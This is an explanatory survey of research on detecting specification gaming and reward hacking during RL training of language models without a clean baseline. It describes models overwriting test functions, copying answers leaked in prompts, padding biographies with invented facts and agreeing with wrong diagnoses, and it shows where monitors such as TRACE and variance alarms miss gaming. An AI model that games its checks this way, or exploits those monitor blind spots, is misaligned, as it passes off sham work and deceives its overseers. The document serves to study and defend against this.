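# Detecting specification gaming without a trustworthy clean baseline

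## What a clean baseline is and three ways to lack one

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing the task the objective stands for. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around sixty cases from artificial agents. In one, the designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Researchers usually call this reward hacking when the objective is a reward that trains a model. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers use that term more broadly, for any exploitation of a scoring function during training or after it.

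Developers now train language models on automatic scores, over far more attempts than anyone can read, so they rely on monitors to find the attempts that gamed the score. Many monitors measure some property of the model's current responses and raise an alarm when it differs enough from the same property in an earlier version's responses. The earlier version serves as a clean baseline, which is a period, a model or a set of responses that the monitor's designers assume contains no gaming. If the assumption is false, the monitor compares gamed responses with other gamed responses and may not raise an alarm.

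### How a model comes to game a test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to show how a model can pass a test without solving the task. The model receives a few numbers and a target, say 3, 5, 7 and 26, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It works with two Python files. One holds the puzzle, with a blank for the expression, and the other holds a function that checks the answer. An honest model passes the test by filling in 3 × 7 + 5. A model can also pass by rewriting the checking function to return "True" for any expression, or by changing the target in the puzzle file to a number it can easily reach.

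The pass is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises. The true objective, which that score stands in for, is a correct expression for the original numbers and target. Khalifa and colleagues computed a reward for each and kept the true reward out of training, so a gamed response is one with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Write access to the test file is the loophole here, and overwriting the function is the exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other exploits in real coding tasks, such as deleting tests, writing special cases for the tests' inputs, and exiting early with a success status. The paper is mainly about agents that find the reference solution in a code repository's later history, which the environment's builders forgot to remove. Real tasks rarely have a second score that is both exact and easy to compute, and without one, evaluators have to infer gaming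 from other evidence.

Reinforcement learning makes a rare exploit common. At each training step the model produces several rollouts, complete attempts at a task with reasoning, actions and answer. The grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. From time to time the developers save a copy, called a checkpoint. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse an idealised version of this process with the sampling noise taken out. Let $p_G$ be the probability that a response is correct and $p_H$ the probability that it passes the grader without being correct. Training maximises their sum, $p = p_G + p_H$, and nothing in the sum separates the two parts. If $q$ is the gamed fraction of the passing responses, there is a stretch of training over which reward rises and correctness falls exactly when, at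 some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as passing responses shift towards gamed ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass. Suppose the pass rate climbs from 50% to 60% while the gamed fraction of passes climbs from 10% to 40%. The reward curve looks healthy, and correct answers have dropped from 45% of responses to 36%.

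The same analysis describes a feedback loop. Gamed responses contribute to each update in proportion to their share of passing responses, so a larger share leads to a greater increase in gaming, unless the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones happen to reduce gaming.

The onset of gaming is the training step at which the gaming share, the fraction of sampled responses that game the score, passes a chosen threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets the threshold at one half, so a run can contain a lot of gaming before its onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested how much the choice of threshold matters. They model the score from a judge (a language model that grades responses) as true quality plus bias plus noise. In ordinary training only the total is visible,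 so they added a known bonus for one feature at a time and tracked it separately. They then measured the onset of each run under twelve pairs of thresholds. In four of their six gamed runs, the onsets fell within fifteen steps of one another. In a run that gave the bonus to a particular output format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

### From a measurement to an alarm

A detector gives each response a score, with higher scores for more suspicious responses. The score might be a judge's rating or the response's distance from typical responses. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms on honest responses, while one that is too high misses gamed responses. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random gamed response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.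 AUC measures only the ranking, so a detector with a near-perfect AUC can still be useless in practice if its threshold is in the wrong place.

The usual way to place it is to score a sample of responses assumed honest and see how high they go. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, set out the standard version, with fraudulent financial transactions as their running example. Given $n$ reference items with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a new item with score $s$ gets the value

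$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $\hat p$ is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. With 999 reference responses and $\alpha = 0.01$, a new response triggers the alarm when no more than nine of the 999 score as high as it does. If the reference set is clean and the new response is an honest one of the same kind, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

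This guarantee is appealing partly because it requires no examples of gaming, and a developer has none when the exploit is new. But it covers only false alarms. How many gamed responses go undetected depends on how much their scores differ from those of honest responses.

In reinforcement learning, the obvious reference is the model before training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a monitor that represents each response as a point in an internal space of the reward model (the model that supplies the training score). The monitor fits the mean and spread of the points from responses produced before reinforcement learning. It counts a later response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the original responses should lie that far out, and reports the fraction of outliers. The TRACE score measures how early in its reasoning a model can already obtain the reward.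 Its threshold also comes from the initial model, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) say in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* is "assumed to exhibit no hacking behavior".

### Three ways the baseline fails

Gaming may begin within the first training steps. A team might calibrate its monitor on rollouts from steps 1 to 50, assuming the model is still too weak to game its tasks. But if one task family has a loophole so easy that a third of the rollouts use it by step 10, the calibration window contains many gamed rollouts, and step 500 looks much like step 50. The model was clean at step zero, but the team sampled too late. In one coding set-up of the TRACE experiments, Wang and colleagues observed hacking from the earliest checkpoints they evaluated.

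Moving the baseline window back does not help if the model already games before training starts. Suppose a company downloads a model that earlier training taught to delete failing tests whenever it gets stuck. The company scores this model at step zero, before any training of its own, and treats the result as normal. Its run has no earlier checkpoint to use instead. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) mentions a real example, gpt-oss-20b, which already games often on one published set of single-turn tasks. Earlier reinforcement learning is one plausible source of such gaming, so a run that starts from a reasoning model may start after the model has learned much of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions that developers had trained further for reasoning, and the reasoning version gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms.

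An inherited exploit can also be very rare at the start. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on example solutions) on data that included a small amount of gaming. The models almost never gamed when reinforcement learning began, but most were exploiting the loophole within 100 steps. If very few of the starting responses show the exploit, they are still a usable reference for later ones, even though the model that wrote them was already primed to game. The comparison fails when the exploit is common at step zero.

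In the third case the comparison data are contaminated, whatever the state of the model in training. Suppose a team collects 1,000 passing solutions from a stronger model and labels them all honest, but 20 are gamed. The team sets its threshold so that the top 1% of the reference set, ten responses, would trigger an alarm. If the detector is good, all ten are gamed, which puts the threshold in the middle of the gamed scores. The monitor then misses about half of later gamed responses of the same kind, but it looks excellent to anyone who counts only false alarms, because honest responses almost never trigger it. Bashari and colleagues prove that when the contaminating items mostly score higher than the clean ones, contamination produces fewer false alarms than the designer asked for and weakens detection. If the contaminating items score low, it can produce too many false alarms instead.

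Filtering on the test result does not prevent this, since gamed responses pass the test by definition. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were gamed. They fine-tuned their models on these solutions, so the models learned the exploit and carried it into the next stage of training.

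### Three jobs that a monitor can have

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. "Detection" can mean noticing that a model's behaviour has changed, deciding whether a particular response is gamed, or estimating what share of responses are gamed.

Detecting a change requires a baseline, but not necessarily a clean one. If gaming rises from 10% of responses to 60%, a comparison with the 10% period can still reveal the rise. A clean baseline matters when nothing has changed, because "no change" means "no gaming" only if there was none to begin with. A change is also not necessarily gaming, since a model that has learned to solve the task behaves differently too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* addresses this problem with a specially trained reward model. In that model's internal space, gamed responses were outliers, while ordinary improved responses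 stayed near the originals. The paper also found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably indicate gaming.

Deciding whether a single response is gamed needs no baseline in principle. Anyone who opens the Countdown test file and finds a function that always returns "True" can tell that it is. But the decision does need knowledge about correctness from outside the training loop, as Moya and colleagues prove. They compare two possible worlds, one in which every passing response is correct and one in which some are gamed. The grader gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record of every prompt, response, pass or fail result, and model parameter. A monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two worlds. Even a monitor that knows gaming exists cannot guarantee the right verdict on any given passing response.

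The theorem allows any pattern of right and wrong answers that fits the grader's verdicts. A reader who knows arithmetic can rule out most of those patterns, so judges who understand the task may still be able to detect gaming. With a clean baseline, the assumption that the early responses were honest supplies correctness labels for all of them without any being checked.

Estimating the gaming share looks as if it should follow from the previous job: classify every response and count. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the description of a competition on estimating such shares, calls the results of this usually suboptimal, and increasingly so as the new data drift from the data that trained the classifier. The reason is visible in a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. If a judge flags a fraction $q_1$ of the gamed responses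 and correctly passes a fraction $q_0$ of the honest ones, then a true share $\theta$ produces a flagged share $f$, and one can solve for the truth:

$$f = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{f + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

A judge that catches 60% of gamed responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag 16% of a sample in which 20% are gamed. If only 2% are gamed, it will flag about 6%, three times the true rate. The formula corrects for both errors without a clean baseline. It does require a set of human-labelled responses that includes gamed ones, because nobody can measure $q_1$ on honest data.

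The correction also needs a decent judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator, the difference between the judge's flag rates on gamed and honest responses, is small. If a judge flags 20% of gamed responses and 15% of honest ones, an error of one percentage point in the overall flagged share moves the estimate by twenty points. The correction also can't recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked transaction agents in commercial use and recognised roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault present. It concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, so the absence of flags is a poor basis for certifying a baseline as clean.

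Researchers who cannot count on a clean baseline have four broad options. They can keep the start of training as the reference and repair it, for instance by finding and removing the gamed responses. They can close or change the suspected loophole in the task and see whether the model still succeeds. They can have a judge or some other detector assess each response on its own. Or they can compare responses and training runs with one another, without assuming that any of them is clean. Which option suits a given training run depends on three disputed questions of fact: how often gaming is already present when training starts, how much gaming can be present before a comparison stops working, and whether the runs, judges and tests being compared all fail on the same exploits.

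## The view that the start of training can still serve as the baseline

A baseline that contains some gaming may still be useful, and the starting model has practical advantages over other references. Every training run begins from a saved model, so the developer always has one, and sampling a few hundred responses from it takes very little compute compared with the run itself. The starting model attempts the same tasks as later checkpoints, with the same prompts and tools, and writes in much the same style. Solutions by people or by another model would differ from the later responses in many ways unrelated to gaming, which could cause false alarms.

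Exploits also tend to spread during training, although in the runs that Deng and colleagues studied, the initial rate did not determine how soon gaming became dominant. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaming share in three kinds of training run. It reached 92% by step 20 on maths problems, 78% by step 30 on logic questions and 81% by step 300 on coding tasks. Even a starting model that games a little is easy to tell apart from checkpoints like these.

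How long the early checkpoints stay usable depends partly on how hard the exploit is to find. Wang and colleagues, who devised the TRACE score, trained models on maths problems whose prompts leaked the answer. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. When the prompt gave the answer as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model took longer, and each extra operation delayed it further, but all the runs ended near the maximum.

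### Distance from a trusted policy

An early version of this approach used a reference that people had checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose management and an Atari game. In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left those commuters stuck. In four of the paper's nine cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew, so trends among smaller networks gave little warning.

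Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. The detector receives a trusted policy, which humans have verified performs acceptably on the true objective, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network rather than an early checkpoint, because the smaller networks had performed reasonably well without gaming.

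The detectors tested all run the unknown policy and, every few steps, compare the probabilities it gives to its possible actions with those the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. The anomaly score is either the average gap over the run or the range of the gaps. Over five tasks and three detectors, AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while another scored 0.88, and nobody could have known which to trust without labels. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the figures are rough, but the detectors that produced them had a reference policy that humans had vouched for.

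The results are mixed partly because a model's behaviour changes when it improves as well as when it games its reward. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a small exploratory study with a single random seed, separates the two kinds of change. The experimenter used a language model with half a billion parameters and a fixed list of 156 words, so that the probability of every guess was known exactly. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle in few guesses. The proxy rewarded coloured tiles, with more for a yellow tile (right letter, wrong place) than for a green one (right letter, right place), so the model could raise its proxy score by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the solution.

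An honest reference model played 2,000 logged games. To evaluate a new model from these logs, the experimenter weighted each game by how much more or less likely the new model was than the reference model to make the same guesses. If the new model plays very differently, a few games get nearly all the weight. Coverage is the effective fraction of logged games that still contribute to the estimate, and the study treats any estimate with coverage below 0.05 as unreliable.

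An alarm on lost coverage would have flagged all three gaming models, but also the model that played best. The gaming models had coverage of 0.00, while an honest model trained with slightly different settings had 0.64. A model with further training in good play, whose true score was roughly twice the reference's, had coverage of 0.03, which was also below the limit. A model that had simply become worse at Wordle had 0.12 and passed.

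The experimenter then looked for a statistic that responds to gaming when distance is held fixed. One honest model, after a change to the randomness of its choices, was about as far from the reference as one of the gaming models. Four of six statistics correctly indicated which of the two was gaming. But none of the six passed the stricter test set in advance, which required a statistic to track the gap between proxy and true scores clearly better than it tracked distance. This second result is weak evidence, because the estimates of the gap relied on the same unstable weights, and the gaming models had learned by imitating a scripted player after seven attempts to produce gaming through reinforcement learning had failed. The two counterexamples to coverage are firmer, since the experimenter measured those models' true scores by having them play.

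The groups in this study differed more clearly in the share of a model's guesses that the reference would almost never have made. That share was at most 5% for the honest models, 12% for the one that had become worse, and 15% or 16% for the gaming models. The experimenter calls this only a candidate pattern, because no gaming model in the study kept to words the reference already favoured. A contaminated baseline would create that case, because guesses that use the exploit would not be rare for a reference that already uses it.

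### The TRACE score

Wang and colleagues also found that distance did not distinguish gaming in their maths runs. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's) and the length of the reasoning changed in similar ways whether or not the model was gaming. They looked instead for a symptom more closely tied to gaming. An exploit usually takes less work than the task, so a gaming model should be able to get the reward after little reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible derivation.

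The score for one response comes from five steps:

1. Cut off the response's reasoning after some fraction of its length.
2. Add a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Estimate the expected proxy reward of that early answer. For maths, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers and took the fraction that earned the reward. For code they generated one program and took the fraction of tests it passed, or gave it full marks if it triggered a loophole in the grader.
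4. Repeat this at other cut-off points and plot the expected reward against the fraction of reasoning kept.
5. Take the area under the curve.

If $r(f)$ is the expected reward when the model keeps a fraction $f$ of its reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df.$$

Suppose an honest response earns no reward until 80% of the reasoning is in place, and the full reward from then on. Its score is 0.2. A response that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.9 at every cut-off, so its score is 0.9.

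In one of the paper's examples, the model must find how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The prompt begins with "24", which looks like a problem number but is the answer. The model's visible reasoning first arrives at a wrong value and then appears to correct itself to 24, but the model already gives 24 when forced to answer early.

The detector flags a response whose score is above the starting model's average. Wang and colleagues justify this threshold by arguing that the model at first earns rewards only on the easiest problems, which need the least reasoning, and later earns them on harder ones, which should need more. A checkpoint that needs less reasoning than the starting model did is therefore suspicious. Their honest runs fit this account, since the average score stayed flat with one reinforcement learning algorithm and fell with another. In gaming runs, it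 rose sharply with both.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on loopholes they had planted. In some runs the prompt leaked the answer, and in others the grader was flawed. The flawed maths grader accepted any negative number, and the flawed code grader accepted any program containing the keyword "else". They compared TRACE with judges that read the model's reasoning, one with 72 billion parameters for maths and one with 32 billion for code. They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of flagged responses that are gamed) and recall (the fraction of gamed responses that are flagged).

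On maths problems with leaked answers, TRACE came close to an F1 of 1.0, while the judge levelled off near 0.7. TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8 when only a quarter or half of the training data had a loophole. The judges did especially badly on the negative-number flaw, because models wrote ordinary reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so judges could find little wrong in the text. TRACE detected the flaw because the early answers were negative too.

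TRACE did less well on code. When gaming was present from the earliest checkpoints, its F1 stayed at about 0.6, while the judge's stayed below 0.1. This is the closest the paper comes to testing gaming that starts at once, but it does not show how much a contaminated threshold contributed to the lower score. The prompt contained a complete solution and an instruction not to use it, and a model hardly needs training to copy a solution. The starting model may therefore have been gaming too, which would have raised the threshold. Coding may also be a harder setting for the method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth what happens when a model can exploit a hint before any training.

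An F1 of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing $g$, the share of responses that are gamed. A detector that flags every response has perfect recall and precision $g$, so its F1 is $2g/(1+g)$. If half the responses are gamed, its F1 is 0.67, which is already above 0.6.

Wang, Pham and colleagues later compared TRACE with their own detector, focusing on the period when gaming was present but not yet dominant. Their paper and the TRACE paper share one author. TRACE reached about 60% on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, and at most 53% in the early steps on maths. Judges did worse, with about 10% on code, about 40% on logic and at most 43% in the early steps on maths. TRACE's near-perfect maths result did not carry over to those early steps, when an alarm would be most useful.

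The score also measures effort, which is only an indirect sign of gaming. On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess from the options and write its reasoning afterwards. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions relied less on their reasoning. Training can also teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer. This raises the score of honest responses, so a threshold fixed at the start of training would produce false alarms.

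### What gaming in the baseline does to a threshold

The effect of contamination depends heavily on where in the baseline the monitor sets its threshold. Suppose honest responses score 0.3 on average and gamed ones 0.8, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that later responses follow the same distributions. The table compares a threshold at the baseline's mean, which TRACE uses, with one at the baseline's 95th percentile.

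| Gaming share in the baseline | Mean: gamed responses caught | Mean: honest responses flagged | 95th percentile: gamed responses caught | 95th percentile: honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 100% | 50% | about 100% | 5% |
| 5% | about 100% | 40% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 10% | about 100% | 31% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.6% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 69% | under 0.1% | 6% | under 0.1% |

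If half the baseline responses are gamed, the baseline's mean is 0.55, midway between the clean and gamed averages. That is 2.5 standard deviations below the gamed average, so a monitor that uses the mean as its threshold still catches 99% of gamed responses. If 90% are gamed, the mean rises to 0.75, half a standard deviation below the gamed average, and the monitor catches 69%. If the threshold is the baseline's 95th percentile instead, it is already about 0.93 when half the responses are gamed, and the monitor catches only 10%.

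A short calculation explains the right-hand side of the table. Let $\tau$ be the fraction of the baseline that lies above the threshold, here 0.05, and let $g$ be the baseline's gaming share. If $H$ and $G$ are the fractions of honest and gamed responses above the threshold, then

$$\tau = (1-g)H + gG.$$

Suppose the two groups barely overlap and $g$ is larger than $\tau$. The gamed responses then fill the whole tail with some left over, so the threshold falls among them and $H$ is close to zero. This leaves

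$$G \approx \frac{\tau}{g}.$$

The detection rate is the tail fraction $\tau$ divided by the gaming share $g$, as in the earlier example of 1,000 reference solutions. But if $g$ is smaller than $\tau$, the threshold falls among the honest responses, so the monitor catches nearly all gaming and wrongly flags a fraction $(\tau-g)/(1-g)$ of honest work.

TRACE's assumption of a clean starting model is less fragile than it sounds, because a threshold at the mean can tolerate a lot of gaming in the baseline. It can do so because it is strict enough to flag half of all honest responses when the baseline is perfectly clean, unless honest scores fall during training, as Wang and colleagues expect when the model moves on to harder problems. A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms cannot use such a threshold. Its designers will normally set the threshold so that only a small tail of baseline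 scores exceeds it, and this fails once gaming makes up more than a few percent of the baseline.

The example also makes detection easier by placing the groups five standard deviations apart. If gamed responses averaged 0.5 instead of 0.8 and made up half of all responses, the mean threshold would catch 84% of them and flag 16% of honest responses.

### Alarms that depend on change

Other monitors raise an alarm when a summary of the whole run changes. Suppose a detector flags a fraction $G$ of gamed responses and $H$ of honest ones, and the gaming share is $g_0$ at the start and $g_t$ at step $t$. The fraction of flagged responses then changes by

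$$(g_t - g_0)(G - H).$$

If 50% of responses are gamed both at the start and at step 500, the change is zero however good the detector is. A threshold at the baseline's mean would still flag 99% of the gamed responses individually.

rlwatch, a Python package for monitoring reinforcement learning runs, uses an alarm of this kind. According to the documentation page rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, the tool ignores the first 50 steps by default because rewards are noisy early on. It measures the variance of the reward over the next 20 steps and freezes that value as the baseline. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. The idea is that rewards become more spread out when some responses have found an exploit and others have not.

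Freezing the baseline this late is risky because gaming may already be widespread. In the maths setting where gaming reached 92% by step 20, a monitor with these defaults would have taken its baseline from steps 51 to 70.

Smaller amounts of gaming can disable the variance alarm too. Take the numbers from the table as rewards, with honest responses earning 0.3 on average and gamed ones 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance at gaming share $g$ is

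$$0.01 + 0.25\,g(1-g).$$

If training starts clean, the variance rises from 0.01 to a peak of 0.0725 when half the responses are gamed. That peak is more than seven times the baseline and triggers a critical alert. If 10% of responses were already gamed when the tool froze its baseline, the baseline is 0.0325, the peak is only 2.2 times as high, and the tool never issues a warning. With these numbers, a gaming share of about 6% in the baseline window is enough to prevent any warning.

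The variance of a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 0.25, so if the baseline pass rate is between about 9% and 91%, the variance cannot triple except through sampling noise.

rlwatch has a second check that needs no frozen baseline. It collects up to 200 individual rewards and tests whether they form more than one cluster, on the theory that honest and gamed responses earn different amounts. That can work when rewards vary continuously and both kinds of response are present. Pass-or-fail rewards form two clusters in any case, and once nearly every response is gamed there may be only one cluster left. The documentation treats the variance check as the primary signal.

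A more elaborate method contrasts two models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what reward it seems to pursue. They take a model from before training on human preferences and the model that came out of it. A separate network sees one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The network's score then serves as a reconstruction of the reward. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, it equals

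$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and the earlier model give to the response. A further step splits this reward into readable features, such as padding or needless caveats, and picks out those that are unusually strong in known examples of gaming. The resulting detector reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 on three types of gaming, against 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward alone and for simple rules such as response length.

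Beigi and colleagues never state that the earlier model must be clean, but their formula implies that it must at least lack the exploit. If training raises the probability of an exploiting response from 1% to 20%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0. If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, the logarithm is 0.7. If it is 20% in both models, the logarithm is zero, and the reconstructed reward gives the exploit no credit. The method can recover only what training changed, which excludes an inherited exploit. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming, which the researchers concede makes it less useful for exploits nobody has anticipated.

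### Repairing the starting baseline

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies for a starting model that already games its specification, but leave all of them to future work. They support each remedy with reasoning rather than experiments.

One suggestion is to replace the mean with a percentile, but the rule $G \approx \tau/g$ shows that the choice of percentile matters a great deal. A threshold at the 95th percentile would make the detector more vulnerable than the mean does. A threshold at the 80th percentile would catch nearly all gaming if gaming made up less than 20% of the baseline. If the baseline were clean, however, it would flag 20% of honest responses. To choose well, the designers need an upper limit on how much the starting model games, which is what they were trying to avoid measuring. Statistical methods that remove suspect responses before setting the threshold face a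 similar difficulty.

Another suggestion is a baseline that mixes several checkpoints. If gaming grows during training, the mixture will contain more of it than the starting model alone. Suppose three checkpoints with gaming shares of 10%, 30% and 80% contribute equally, for a combined share of 40%. In the example above, a 95th-percentile threshold would then catch about 12% of gamed responses, down from 50% with the first checkpoint alone. Mixing helps only a monitor whose threshold was too low to begin with. A threshold at the mean, for example, would still catch more than 99% of gamed responses, and its false alarms would fall from 31% to about 2%.

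Researchers can also use TRACE scores without a threshold from the starting model. In a case study, Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the planted loophole, an answer disguised as a problem number. But this was easier than finding an unknown loophole, because Wang and colleagues had told the model that gamed cases typically have hints at the beginning of the prompt.

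The most promising suggested repair is to set the threshold on a small curated set of tasks believed to be free of loopholes. Even a model that games whenever it can has to solve these tasks honestly, so its scores on them show how honest solutions score. The same set could correct for models that learn to write more than they need. If the average score on the curated tasks rises from 0.30 to 0.40 during training, the designers can raise the threshold by 0.10. The starting model then remains a useful reference even if it games other tasks.

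The curated tasks need to be about as hard as the training tasks. If they are much easier, honest responses to them will reach the answer early, and the threshold will be too high to catch moderate cases of gaming on the training tasks. Someone also has to establish that the curated tasks contain no loophole. This is easier when the loophole is a leaked answer, which can be deleted from the prompt, than when it is an unnoticed flaw in the grader.

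## The view that the task should be altered to create a reference

A set of tasks known to be free of loopholes can repair a baseline taken from the start of training. Some researchers instead drop that baseline and alter the task. If a model's success depends on a loophole, closing the loophole should end the success, no matter when the model learned the exploit. If a model games half its passes at both step zero and step 500, an alarm that detects change won't go off, but closing the loophole should remove about half the passes at each step.

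Altering the task also avoids the limit that Moya and colleagues proved for monitors that see only the training record. The altered task produces new verdicts, and its designer knows something that isn't in the record, such as that the hint in the prompt is wrong or that no honest solution can pass. The designer has to know the task well to do this, but no longer has to assume that the model's past behavior was clean.

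### Swapping a leaked answer

To measure how well the TRACE score worked, Wang and colleagues first had to establish which responses were gamed. They used counterfactual tests, which repeat a task with the suspected loophole removed or altered and check whether the model still succeeds. When the flaw was in the grader, they kept the response and scored it again with a correct grader. When the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and ran the model again. They counted a response as gamed if the model succeeded with the correct answer in the prompt and failed with the wrong one.

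On this view, a wrong hint is a stricter test than no hint. If the hint is missing, a model that usually copies may solve the problem instead, and its copying goes undetected. If the hint is wrong, copying it produces a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the gradient-fingerprint detector, labelled maths and code responses by the same rule. In one of their maths examples, the prompt leaks the answer 6 and the model writes a plausible derivation of 6, but without the hint it answers 5. The multiple-choice logic questions had no hint to swap, so the researchers used GPT-5 to judge the reasoning instead.

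Suppose a model passes 100 problems when the prompt leaks the right answer, but only 40 of them when the prompt leaks a wrong one. Changing the leaked answer turns 60% of the passes into failures. That figure equals the share of passes due to gaming only under fairly strong assumptions.

The first is that the model would have passed all 100 again if nothing had changed. Models sample their answers with some randomness, so an honest model with an 80% chance on each problem would lose about 20 of its 100 passes in any repeat. Rerunning the 100 problems with the right hint still in place gives an estimate of this loss. If 90 pass, about ten of the 60 losses are due to chance and the other 50 to the swap.

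The test also requires that a wrong hint not change answers the model works out honestly. A model might derive the correct answer, notice that it disagrees with the number in the prompt, and change its answer. A run with no hint helps separate such cases from problems the model cannot solve. Leaving chance aside, suppose 55 problems pass with no hint, including the 40 that survived the wrong hint. The 60 losses are then 45 problems the model cannot solve unaided and 15 it can solve but gets wrong with the wrong hint. The test cannot show whether the model copied or solved those 15 the first time.

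Finally, the method requires that the 40 surviving passes were honest. But a model may have copied an answer it could have worked out itself, or used a different loophole. For example, if the grader accepts any negative number, a model that always gives a negative number will pass whichever hint it sees.

### Training a twin with the loophole closed

The same idea can apply to a whole training run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with loopholes. For each environment, they also trained twins from the same starting model with the loophole closed. They ran every configuration with ten random seeds.

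In the coding environment, the prompt contains a programming problem and the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests. If the model's response defines its own run_tests, that definition replaces the real tests. In an earlier version of this environment, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses before training. It learned to overwrite the tests within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and by the end it gamed 79% of the evaluation problems. In the 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues counted a run as gaming once gamed responses outnumbered correct ones or correctness collapsed. All ten runs on the standard, harder problems met this definition, compared with six of ten on an easier set.

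The medical environment rewards answers that agree with a physician's. Its loophole is that the patient's message ends with a leading question that suggests a wrong diagnosis half the time. A model that agrees with a wrong suggestion still earns half marks. The twin trains without the leading questions.

The biography environment scores a one-paragraph biography for detail, correctness and writing quality. The loophole is simply a double weight on detail, and the twin trains with equal weights. The averages on test biographies were:

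| Score | Before training | Twin, loophole closed | Loophole open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

With the loophole open, the model learned to pad its biographies with invented dates, names and institutions. Correctness is measured only against the opening part of the subject's Wikipedia article, so some true details also count as errors, but the pattern is still clear. Correctness fell from 0.23 in the starting model to 0.11, whereas honest training would have reached 0.49, judging by the twin. Using the starting model as the reference would therefore have made the problem look smaller.

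The sum in the last row is higher for the gaming model than for the twin even with equal weights, so a developer who compared total scores would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The gaming shows only in the separate components, so the designer has to know which quantity the exploit lowers. Wong and colleagues used the baseline scores to define gaming as a correctness score below 0.20 together with a detail score above 0.70.

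In the medical environment, the model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, so the start of training was a contaminated baseline. A twin only partly solves this. Its score on tasks without leading questions is a clean measure of medical ability, because it cannot come from agreeing with them. But its behaviour on leading questions may still be contaminated, because it started with the same habit of agreeing and nothing in its training specifically discouraged it.

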